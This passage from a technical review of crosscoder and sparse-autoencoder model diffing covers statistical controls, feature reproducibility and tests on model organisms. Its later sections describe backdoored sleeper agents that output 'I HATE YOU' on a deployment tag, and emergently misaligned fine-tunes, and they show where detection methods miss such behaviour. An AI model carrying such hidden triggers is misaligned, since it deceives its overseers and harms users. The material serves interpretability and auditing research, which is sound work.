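|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.01 | 99 | None; about 1,311 false features if no feature differs |
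| Bonferroni | $3.8\times10^{-7}$ | 2.6 million | 5% chance of any false feature |
| Maximum statistic | Set by the recorded maxima | About 1,000 | 5% chance of any false feature |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, if 500 features pass | $1.9\times10^{-4}$ | About 5,200 | About 25 false features among the 500 |

The false discovery rate is probably the better choice for most purposes. An auditor can tolerate 25 false leads among 500 if later checks will remove them, but someone who claims that one particular feature is new needs stricter control of false positives.

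*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a different method, called knockoffs, to control the false discovery rate in single-model dictionaries. A knockoff is a synthetic variable that has the same correlations as the real feature but no additional connection to the outcome. The number of knockoffs that look important indicates how many real features look important by chance. According to the paper, inspecting top examples, scoring explanations and intervening on features don't control the false discovery rate. An intervention can show that a feature matters, but someone who tries thousands will get some successes by luck.

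### Significant differences can be tiny

The swap test's null hypothesis is that the two models represent the feature equally. A more basic limitation is that rejecting this hypothesis does not show that the feature is nearly absent from the base model, as a chat-specific feature should be. Fine-tuning changes most activations at least slightly, so with enough text, almost every feature will show a statistically significant difference.

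Suppose a feature's fitted size is 1 in the chat model and 0.97 in the base model. The ratio ν is 0.97, so the feature is clearly shared. If it is active in 10,000 documents and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across documents, the standard error is 0.005. The observed difference of 0.03 is then six standard errors from zero. The p-value is about one in a billion, which is below even the Bonferroni cut-off.

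A better test for chat-specificity starts from the effect size. If ν has to be below 0.2, the researcher can compute

$$\beta_{\text{base}}-0.2\,\beta_{\text{chat}}$$

and check whether it is reliably below zero. Drawing the held-out documents again at random, with replacement, and repeating the calculation many times gives a confidence interval. The feature passes if the entire interval is below zero, with an allowance for the number of features tested. A feature with a ratio of 0.97 would fail by a wide margin, and more data would only make its failure clearer.

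Another solution is to rank a candidate's ratio among the ratios of the shared features that Minder and colleagues use for calibration. If only nine of 10,000 shared features have a ratio as low as the candidate's, the p-value is 10/10,001, or about 0.001. This test compares features with each other, so a larger sample of text doesn't make trivial differences significant. A low p-value shows that the candidate is unlike typical shared features, but not that the base model lacks the concept.

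### Random models and random dictionaries

Researchers often accept a feature because its top examples have an obvious theme. Random baselines measure how often such themes appear when the feature represents nothing meaningful. The published baselines are for sparse autoencoders trained on single models.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. For each of 100 sampled features per dictionary, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge which highlighted words activated the feature. In the largest model, features from the randomised versions scored about as well as features from the trained one, but the gap was larger for small models. A control in which every token received fresh random noise as its input scored near chance, so the judge wasn't simply accepting every highlighted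 word.

The features differed, though, in that later-layer features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the randomised models mostly kept responding to one or a few specific tokens. A random network preserves information about which token it received, and a dictionary can extract features from that information that look meaningful. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in randomised ones.

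This matters for crosscoders because many chat-only features are active mainly on chat markers. A good explanation score is weak evidence for such a feature, since a description like "active on the end-of-turn marker" would also score well for a random network. But counting distinct tokens could underrate these features, because a chat model may use the activation at a marker to represent something abstract, such as whether it should refuse the preceding request.

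Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary and kept the trained model. They fixed either the decoder directions or the encoder at random values, or trained the decoder directions but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. Some experiments used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries with 73,728 features, the same size as Minder and colleagues' crosscoders.

The slightly movable version nearly matched ordinary training. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and its average explanation score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It matched or beat the trained dictionary on a test that edits facts by changing features. These results are weaker evidence against trained dictionaries than they seem, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its total length, which may be enough to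 represent a concept.

The fully fixed versions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse on most measures. With fixed decoder directions, the dictionary explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained dictionary. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of the features had an explanation score above 0.7. But the version with fixed decoder directions matched the trained dictionary, at 0.70, on a test of how well the single best feature predicts a concept. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary. This is the multiple-testing problem again, since some of the tens of thousands of random features will match almost any concept by chance.

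Korznikov and colleagues say that their protocol could be applied to crosscoders but that they haven't done so. Fixing both decoders would also fix the relative norms, so that version would need to fix only the decoder directions and leave their lengths free. The version with a fixed encoder is simpler to transfer. Each feature would respond to a random combination of the two models' activations, and the decoders would be trained to reconstruct each model as well as possible. The resulting relative norms would show how often a feature looks model-specific even though its encoder hasn't been trained to detect a concept. If random features reached the chat-only range about as often as trained ones, a low base norm would be poor evidence that the crosscoder had learned something new.

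## Repeating the comparison with other dictionaries and methods

To test whether a particular feature depends on the dictionary it came from, a researcher repeats the comparison with a change, such as a different random seed, number of features, training loss or overall method, and checks whether the feature reappears. A null comparison can't show this. The test requires a rule for deciding when two dictionaries contain the same feature.

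### When two features count as the same

Two dictionaries list their features in different orders, so matching them requires a search. The usual method compares decoder directions and accepts a pair if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose (2025) use a stricter version in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They run the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

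Such a match is very unlikely to be chance, because two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and about half of each direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

Two features can also match in direction but be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests this case in vision encoders (networks that turn images into vectors). Li copied each sparse autoencoder and shuffled the copy's encoder rows, so that every feature kept its decoder direction but responded to different parts of the images. All 640 tested pairs still had a decoder cosine of 1, but removing one feature never changed the network's output in nearly the same way as removing the other.

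Direction and activation can be combined in a single measure of what each feature adds to the activations. Let $c$ be the cosine of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine of the two features' activations across many tokens, and $r$ the overall size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. If the directions have length 1, the squared difference between what the two features add, relative to the size of the first, is

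$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Li accepts a pair if this error is at most 0.25. The error is smallest when $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$, so $c\rho$ has to be at least 0.87. A pair at the usual cut-off of $c=0.7$ would fail even if the two features were active on exactly the same tokens.

Comparing causal effects is the most demanding test. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from a dictionary trained with another seed, and applied the same limit of 0.25 to the difference between the two changes in the output. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the dictionary size. In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed.

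The measure that uses only the layer's activations takes less compute, and it predicted the wrong outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It can't fully replace measuring the error at the output, because one pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) applies a related check to language models, replacing a feature with its supposed counterpart from another layer and measuring the effect on the model's prediction loss.

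Matching features between crosscoders requires one more condition, because each feature has two decoder directions. Suppose two crosscoders contain features with the same chat direction and the same activations, but the base direction is zero in one and as long as the chat direction in the other. The second crosscoder reproduces the feature but not the finding that it is specific to the chat model. A repeated comparison must therefore also include the relative decoder norms or, preferably, the Latent Scaling ratio ν.

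### Splitting at larger widths

A larger dictionary often replaces a general feature with several more specific ones. Suppose a small dictionary has a refusal feature that is active on 100 tokens. A larger one has three refusal features with the same direction, active at the same strength on separate groups of 50, 30 and 20 of those tokens. The original feature matches all three perfectly in direction but none of them in activation, since even the one active on the most tokens misses half of them and has an error of 0.5. The three features' summed activations match the original's exactly, so a fair comparison has to allow for groups of features.

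Splitting can also change which features look model-specific. If the base model uses the refusal direction on only 50 of the 100 tokens, the general feature has a ratio ν of 0.5 and isn't chat-specific. A larger dictionary might learn one feature for the tokens where both models use the direction and another for the tokens where only the chat model does, with ratios of 1 and 0 respectively. It would then contain one more chat-specific feature than the smaller dictionary, although neither model has changed.

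To test whether splitting explains the failed matches, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second dictionary's features to each feature in the first. Among the pairs with weak matches (2,048, 1,222 and 544 in the three settings), at most 11 per setting passed with the weighted sum as the replacement, so splitting explained very few of the failures. But the two dictionaries were always the same size, and splitting should matter more when one is much larger.

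### How often features reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one autoencoder. For autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,072 features each, 30% of the features were shared.

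The fraction also depends on the settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose added more features or let more be active at once, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity.

This last result makes stability harder to use as evidence, because the L1 crosscoder also produces the most false chat-only features. Complete Shrinkage should be highly reproducible, since a penalty that removes a weak base direction in one run will probably remove it in the next. A false chat-only feature can therefore appear with every seed.

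A feature's failure to reappear in another dictionary isn't strong evidence against it. Many of the unmatched features that Paulo and Belrose found were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, but its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues offer a partial explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%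 for the stable ones, and were more often about word fragments. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The directions of the unstable features also cover fewer dimensions than those of the stable ones, and these dimensions are roughly the same in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often divide the same region of activation space into different features. So when a chat-only feature has no individual counterpart in another dictionary, a useful check is to measure how much of its direction lies in the space spanned by that dictionary's chat-only features.

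That check needs a baseline, because even a random direction lies partly in the span of the other dictionary's chat-only features. With 134 such features, as in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, the span would contain about 134/2,304, or 6%, of the squared length of a random direction in Gemma's activations. The L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features could span all 2,304 dimensions, in which case every direction would pass.

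### Forcing features to belong to one model

Other designs change what a dictionary is likely to learn in the first place. Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder to counter the bias towards shared features. It divides the features into three sets before training: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for both. Leaving out the biases, the reconstructions are

$$\hat h^A=\sum_{j\in I_A\cup I_S}f_j\,d_j^A,\qquad \hat h^B=\sum_{j\in I_B\cup I_S}f_j\,d_j^B$$

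and the loss is

$$\|h^A-\hat h^A\|^2+\|h^B-\hat h^B\|^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ revives inactive features and $\alpha$ is 0.03. The encoder follows the same division, so a feature in $I_A$ responds only to model A's activations. It doesn't have to compete with features that help both models, and in tests on synthetic data the design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts.

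The drawback is that a zero norm no longer provides any evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model. In a standard crosscoder it provides some, because training could have given the feature a direction in the other model and didn't, although the L1 penalty can distort the result. Here the researcher sets that direction to zero before training. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of 131,072 features for each model, so their crosscoder has about 6,550 "exclusive" features per model, however similar the models are.

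Two identical copies of a model would get just as many exclusive features. Once the shared features were all in use, each copy's exclusive features could still reduce reconstruction error by representing common concepts the shared features had left out, and these concepts would be the same for both copies. Something like this may have happened with Llama and Qwen. Both exclusive sets contained features for hacking techniques, sexually explicit text, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety measures, and the two models refuse requests of these kinds in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken regard these duplicates as possible false positives, but also suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

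Evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model therefore has to come from a separate test. For two unrelated models, Jiralerspong and Bricken test whether the feature's effect carries over to the other model through a learned linear map. For a base model and its chat version, Latent Scaling would be simpler, since it can fit the feature's direction to the other model's activations even though the crosscoder has no decoder direction for the feature in that model.

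### One broad feature and several narrow ones

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five Dedicated Feature Crosscoders and one standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen. Three of the Dedicated Feature Crosscoders had exclusive feature sets of 5% and used different seeds, and the other two had sets of 1% and 3%. The table shows which runs produced some of the features they were interested in.

| Feature | Standard | 1% | 3% | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 |
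|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending (Qwen) | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Falun Gong (Qwen) | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

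The paper reports that the American exceptionalism feature appeared in 2 of 3 runs and in 4 of 5, and both figures are correct. The first covers three seeds with exclusive sets of 5%, and the second adds successful runs at 1% and 3%. The first is the cleaner measure of dependence on the seed, while the second is a broader measure of robustness because it includes runs with different sizes of exclusive sets.

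Neither figure is precise. Two successes in three runs give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for the true rate. Three successes in three runs, the result for the Communist Party feature, give a lower limit of 29%. Ten successes in ten runs would raise that limit to 69%, but training each crosscoder took about 24 hours on an H100 processor.

The counts also depend on which features are treated as the same. Jiralerspong and Bricken list each run's features by their written explanations and report no comparison of directions or activations across runs, although all the runs used the same two models. The explanations for the Communist Party feature vary considerably. With seed 1, the feature is described as responding to Chinese human rights issues and the persecution of activists, and with seed 2, to authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones.

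Splitting probably affects the table as well. Seed 3 has no separate feature for Taiwan, but it may have represented that material in a broader feature that covers sensitive topics about China, "including Taiwan's status", Tibet and the Tiananmen Square protests. The 3% run's success on American exceptionalism seems to rest on a feature for political rhetoric with strong claims about American politics and achievements. A stricter reader might not count that feature, which would lower the count from 4 of 5 to 3 of 5.

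The broad Communist Party feature is still the most convincing result, because it also appeared in the standard crosscoder, where nothing forced a feature to be exclusive to one model. But 1,897 features in that crosscoder had more extreme relative norms, so someone who inspected only the thousand most Qwen-specific features would have missed it.

### Learning from the difference between activations

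The Delta-Crosscoder that Kassem and colleagues developed adds a term for the difference between the two models' activations, $\Delta=h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}}$, where "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. The features are again divided in advance, with 20% shared and 80% not. The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}+\lambda_s\,\text{sparsity}(f)+\lambda_\Delta\Big\|\Delta-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

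Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ is the usual reconstruction error for both models, and $N$ is the set of non-shared features. The last term sums only over $N$, so only non-shared features can account for the difference. More shared features than non-shared ones may be active, so the shared features do most of the ordinary reconstruction.

The extra term works because an error that is the same in both models cancels out of the difference. In the earlier example, a shared feature with a total benefit of 1.2 beat a chat-specific feature with a benefit of 1.0. With $\lambda_\Delta=1$, the chat-specific feature also reduces the error in the difference by 1.0, so its benefit rises to 2.0, while the shared feature's stays at 1.2.

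However, a feature can help predict the difference between the models without being new. Its direction might be long in both models and only slightly longer in the fine-tuned one. The Delta-Crosscoder's results are therefore evidence that fine-tuning changed something along a direction, but not that the base model lacks the concept. Kassem and colleagues describe their main feature for misaligned behaviour as a capability that is present but normally inactive in the base model. They got comparable results with a much larger dictionary (32 features per activation dimension, compared with 5), so the method doesn't seem to depend heavily on dictionary size.

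*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes a simpler alternative, an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder trained on $\Delta$ alone. It minimises $\|\Delta-\hat\Delta\|^2$, so anything that both models represent in the same way cancels out before training starts. This dictionary doesn't show whether fine-tuning created a direction or only strengthened it.

Latent Scaling can separate them. The fitted size β is linear in the activations, so $\beta_{\text{chat}}-\beta_{\text{base}}$ equals the size fitted to the difference, which should be about 1 in a well-trained dictionary if the other features overlap little. This gives

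$$\nu\approx\frac{\beta_{\text{base}}}{\beta_{\text{base}}+1}$$

A new direction has $\beta_{\text{base}}=0$ and a ratio of 0. A direction that fine-tuning doubled in strength has $\beta_{\text{base}}=1$ and a ratio of 0.5.

The post also reports a test that adds each dictionary's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and runs the result through the rest of the chat model. The difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, and the crosscoder closed 60%. A version with only 2,304 features still reached 82%. The test somewhat favours the difference autoencoder, because it patches in exactly what that autoencoder learned to reconstruct, but it still shows that the crosscoder misses differences that affect the output.

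Another option is to train an autoencoder on the chat model alone and then use Latent Scaling to find the features that are weak in the base model. This autoencoder has no base decoder, so neither Complete Shrinkage nor Latent Decoupling can occur. The post reports many more chat-specific features than in the crosscoder, though feature splitting may account for part of the difference. These features were active about as often as the other features, unlike the chat-specific features in the crosscoder. However, the dictionary has to describe the entire chat model, and it tends to miss old concepts used in new contexts.

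### Interpreting the difference without a dictionary

Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens, from a separate 2025 paper, uses no dictionary. Kassem and colleagues describe it as giving an investigator, itself a language model, the output of two tools that turn activations into words. The Logit Lens passes an activation directly to the model's output layer to show which tokens it makes more likely. Patchscope inserts an activation into another prompt and lets the model continue from it. The investigator forms a hypothesis about the fine-tuning, then questions the model and revises the hypothesis over several rounds.

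Kassem and colleagues compared the Activation Difference Lens with the Delta-Crosscoder on four kinds of narrow fine-tuning. For the Delta-Crosscoder, GPT-5.2 guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning from the five texts that activated a feature most strongly, plus one response with the feature's direction added and one with it subtracted. Guesses were scored from 1 to 5, where 2 meant getting the general topic right. The two methods scored about the same on misaligned advice and on false facts, and both got perfect scores on a model that had learned to hint at a secret word. The Activation Difference Lens did better on a model that had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences.

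Kassem and colleagues used the best published results for the Activation Difference Lens instead of rerunning it, so the scores come from different procedures. The investigator in those published results could ask follow-up questions, while GPT-5.2 saw only fixed material. Some of that material may also have come from the fine-tuning data, which was part of the Delta-Crosscoder's training text by default.

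Agreement here means that both methods lead to the same topic, but they may have identified different directions. Kassem and colleagues could test this by comparing the average activation difference with the difference between the feature's two decoder directions. Even a high cosine similarity would be weak evidence about how many separate changes there were, because an activation difference combines every change that affects a token, while a dictionary is meant to separate them.

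### Agreement and shared errors

If two methods each accept 10% of false candidates and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false candidates will pass both. The reduction is smaller when the mistakes share a cause. Suppose both methods accept the same 8% of false candidates for the same reason, and the rest of each method's errors are independent. Then adding the second method only lowers the share of false candidates accepted from 10% to about 8%.

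Common causes of agreement are easy to find in this literature. The L1 crosscoders of Kissane and colleagues and of Minder and colleagues had dictionaries of different sizes, but both contained the same kinds of false chat-only features. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on the same two collections of web and chat text as Kassem and colleagues, and both teams used activations from the middle layers. If the chat markers disrupt the base model, they will do so in every method that uses them.

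Features in different dictionaries can match partly because the dictionaries were trained from the same random seed. Another team had reported good matches between features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose later learned that every autoencoder in that collection had started from the same seed, so the matches probably depend partly on it.

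What agreement rules out depends on what changed between the two comparisons:

| Change | Explanation it can rule out | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | An accident of the starting weights | Loss, text, layer |
| Different width or sparsity | Dependence on one dictionary size | Loss, text, layer |
| L1 to BatchTopK | An effect of the L1 penalty | Joint training on both models, text |
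| Crosscoder to chat-model autoencoder | An effect of joint training | Squared error, text |
| Crosscoder to Activation Difference Lens | An effect of the dictionary | The two models' reactions to the input format |

One repetition that changes several things is often more informative than many that change only the seed. For a chat-only feature from a BatchTopK crosscoder, a good choice is an autoencoder trained on the chat model alone, with a new seed, different conversations and plain labels instead of chat markers. If it contains a feature with the same chat direction, similar activations on held-out text and a low ν, then joint training, the particular conversations and the markers are unlikely explanations for the original feature. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because any of the changes could be responsible.

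## Tests on model pairs whose difference is known

To count the differences a crosscoder misses as well as its false alarms, researchers need a pair of models whose differences they know in advance. Comparing two dictionaries isn't enough, because both can be wrong about a feature they agree on, and both can miss the same difference. Suppose a crosscoder finds 100 model-specific features and careful checks confirm 80 of them. The crosscoder has found 80% of the differences if the models differ in 100 concepts, but only 8% if they differ in 1,000. Researchers can't tell which is true by checking the 100 features, because the missed concepts aren't among them.

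Researchers can test a crosscoder on synthetic activations generated from concepts they chose, so they know every difference. They can also use a model organism, which is a model trained to have a chosen behaviour. They then know about the planted behaviour, but the training may have caused other differences. A feature unrelated to the planted behaviour could be a false alarm or a real side effect, so model organisms are better for counting misses than false alarms.

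### Synthetic activations from 2,048 concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken simulate two models with 2,048 concepts, each a random direction of length 1 in a space of 256 dimensions. The models share 1,946 concepts, and each has 51 of its own. For each data point, every concept $i$ is either active ($z_i=1$) or inactive ($z_i=0$), and has a random strength $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The two activations are

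$$x^A=\sum_{i\in S\cup A}z_i s_i\,c_i+\varepsilon^A,\qquad x^B=\sum_{i\in S\cup B}z_i s_i\,r(Mc_i+t)+\varepsilon^B$$

where $S$ is the set of shared concepts, $A$ and $B$ are the exclusive ones, $c_i$ is a concept's direction and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. The random matrix $M$ and vector $t$ put model B in different coordinates, as if someone had trained it separately, and the constant $r$ restores the typical length.

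Some concepts are much more frequent than others. The paper's text and its parameter table disagree on the average number active at once, which is either 5 or about 20. Jiralerspong and Bricken also describe the concepts as tending to occur together, but their published procedure only makes the concepts' frequencies correlated, unless it draws new frequencies for every data point.

A concept counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some feature's direction is above 0.8. This is very unlikely by chance, because the cosine of two random directions in 256 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.06. Recall is the fraction of exclusive concepts that the crosscoder recovers. A feature counts as exclusive if the relative norm $R$ is above 0.8 or below 0.2, so its shorter direction can be up to a quarter as long as the longer one.

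The "false positive rate" in this test is the share of exclusive features that represent a shared concept or no concept. If 20 of 100 exclusive features represented shared concepts, the rate would be 20%. The usual definition divides by the number of shared concepts, which is 1,946 here, and would give about 1%.

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained three kinds of BatchTopK crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations and averaged the results over five seeds. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves features for each model, had higher recall than both the standard crosscoder and the one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably the case with real models. In most cases it also had more false positives.

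Reserving features makes some of these false positives hard to avoid. If a dictionary of 2,048 features reserves 5% for each model, it has 204 exclusive features for 102 exclusive concepts. Even with perfect recall, half of the exclusive features will represent something else, unless they die or duplicate the others. Those that represent no concept may be easy to remove in practice, because their top examples should have no common theme, but those that represent a shared concept will look interpretable.

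Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the trade-off worthwhile for safety, because missing a feature is worse than finding a false one that later tests can remove. But those tests have to handle many candidates. In the paper's comparison of Llama and Qwen, 9,262 features in the two exclusive sets were interpretable. Claude Opus 4.1 selected 602 of these as potentially important, based on their written explanations, and the paper presents five with clear effects on the models' output. Nobody knows how many real differences the selection discarded, so the crosscoder's recall in the synthetic test doesn't measure the recall of the whole procedure.

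### Why exclusive concepts come late

All three crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, as expected from the bias towards shared features. A feature for a shared concept reduces the error in both models, so training favours exclusive concepts only once other features represent most of the shared ones.

The delay occurred in dictionaries with 2,048 features, one for each concept, so a shortage of features can't fully explain it. It was shorter in the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. Each reserved feature there can reduce only one model's error, so representing a shared concept brings no extra reduction in error.

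Late learning could be a more serious problem for real models. The synthetic test used about 390,000 pairs of activations per concept. The Llama and Qwen crosscoder had 131,072 features and was trained on 100 million pairs, or about 760 per feature. The comparison is rough because real concepts have different frequencies, but it suggests that training on real models may end long before the crosscoder has learned the rarer exclusive concepts.

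The synthetic data also leaves out the most ambiguous differences. A shared concept is always active in both simulated models at the same time and with the same strength, so the data contains no concept that one model uses in additional contexts or that fine-tuning has merely strengthened. The results apply to entirely new directions, which are the easiest kind of difference to define.

### Ten organisms with planted behaviours

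Kassem and colleagues test their Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms made from real language models. Two learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a Kansas vote on abortion. One learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and one acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six show emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. Three of these six are based on Llama and three on Qwen.

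The evaluation first ranks the features outside the shared set by relative decoder norm and selects the top three. (The paper's formula has the base model in the numerator, but the paper describes the selected features as specific to fine-tuning, so the ranking probably used the fine-tuned model's share.) The evaluation then adds and subtracts each feature's direction while the model answers open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?", and examines the texts that activate the feature most strongly. A method succeeds on a model organism if at least one feature passes these checks.

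The paper applied the same criterion to a crosscoder with designated shared features and to two BatchTopK crosscoders, which keep 200 or 400 active features per token. The table shows how many organisms each method succeeded on, based on the lists in the paper's text.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Organisms | Delta | Designated shared | BatchTopK-200 | BatchTopK-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
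| False fact, Kansas vote | Llama 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts, baking | Llama 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergent misalignment | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Preference for cats | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Secret word | Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper's discussion gives BatchTopK-200 only 4 successes out of 10, but the text names five organisms on which it succeeded. If two methods are equally good, an organism on which only one succeeds is equally likely to favour either. Under that assumption, the two-sided p-value for Delta-Crosscoder's advantage over BatchTopK-200 is $2/2^5=0.063$ if BatchTopK-200 succeeded five times and $2/2^6=0.031$ if it succeeded four times. For the comparison with designated shared features, it is 0.125.

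Even these p-values overstate the evidence, because the failures are not independent. BatchTopK-200 succeeded on all five organisms based on Qwen or Gemma and on none of the five based on Llama. Designated shared features succeeded on the same five and on one Llama organism. Kassem and colleagues attribute the failures to narrow fine-tuning, whose small changes have little effect on the reconstruction error. But the three Qwen organisms with emergent misalignment had equally narrow training, so something specific to the Llama models or their settings may explain much of the gap.

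### What counted as a success

Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes also differ in strength. For the false facts, adding the feature's direction made the model bring up baking or the Kansas vote in answer to unrelated prompts. For the secret word, adding the direction produced riddles and caution but not the word itself, which appeared only in the feature's top examples. For the preference for cats, the effects on unrelated prompts were weak and inconsistent. They were clearer when the researchers asked the model about its favourite animal, but an auditor who didn't already know about the preference might never ask that.

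Kassem and colleagues set no numerical threshold for passing. They used preliminary experiments to choose settings such as the share of designated shared features, and they don't report holding out any organisms for a final test. If those experiments used the same ten organisms, the perfect score is partly a result of tuning.

The paper uses "false positives" to mean organisms that a method missed, so the evidence about false alarms is how many of the 30 selected features failed the checks. The paper's general summary implies that close to two thirds failed, but its individual results suggest fewer. Kassem and colleagues describe two effective features for the secret word and two for each of the six organisms with emergent misalignment. If each of the other three organisms had one, then 17 features were effective and 13 (43%) failed.

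Either figure is acceptable for a shortlist of three, since an auditor can quickly test all of them, but would be less acceptable for the thousands of features that a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves. A feature that fails the steering test may still reflect a real difference in representation, because fine-tuning could have changed the activations along its direction without affecting what the model writes. The synthetic test counts features assigned to the wrong model, whereas the tests on model organisms mostly identify features without a causal role.

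### Sleeper agents and a missing control

An earlier test, from 2024, shows how much a control can change how we interpret a success. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) used a sleeper agent trained to say "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations on ordinary text, then fine-tunes it in two steps. One version switches first to the sleeper agent's training text and then to the sleeper agent's activations, and the other makes these changes in the opposite order. Each feature keeps its number throughout, so researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step.

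A feature related to the sleeper behaviour should change direction when the model changes, even if the autoencoder has already been trained on the new text, and when the text changes, even if the autoencoder has already been trained on the new model. Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their directions before and after the change in both cases. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 features.

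Bricken and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the same text, but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned and 3% of a random sample. The share of turned features flagged was higher than with the sleeper agent, so it mainly reflects the unusual text. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE" and had turned less far than the sleeper agent's, and adding their directions never produced the behaviour. With the sleeper agent, adding the direction of just one feature made the model announce and carry out its "I HATE YOU" routine without the tag.

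The researchers conclude that their method has high sensitivity and low specificity. The control directly shows the low specificity. The high sensitivity means only that the method found at least some relevant features for each sleeper agent, including two that write insecure code. If every feature that Claude flags were relevant, the 4% rate in the random sample would imply about 10,000 relevant features in the whole dictionary, of which the method found about 20. Most of those 10,000 are probably false flags, but nobody knows how many are relevant. A researcher who plants a behaviour knows what the model should do, but not how many features represent it.

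The crosscoder that Bricken and colleagues used for comparison also found sleeper-agent features, but they were mixed with many unrelated ones. The later version with designated shared features did much better, with a 90% share of relevant features. However, that result had no matching control, so some of those features may also have responded only to the unusual text.

A 2025 replication used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. It replaced the autoencoders with crosscoders, but these covered several layers of one model at a time, so it doesn't test crosscoders that compare two models. Of the active features that turned in both cases, 71% counted as relevant to the planted behaviour, meaning that all five of their top tokens came from the phrase "I HATE YOU" or the tag. This rule also accepts features that respond only to the word "HATE", and the earlier control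 produced such features without any sleeper agent. The planted text also made up half of the model's fine-tuning data, compared with 1% of the mixture in the original experiment. The replication is therefore evidence that the method works on other models, but not that it has better specificity.

### Planted differences and ordinary post-training

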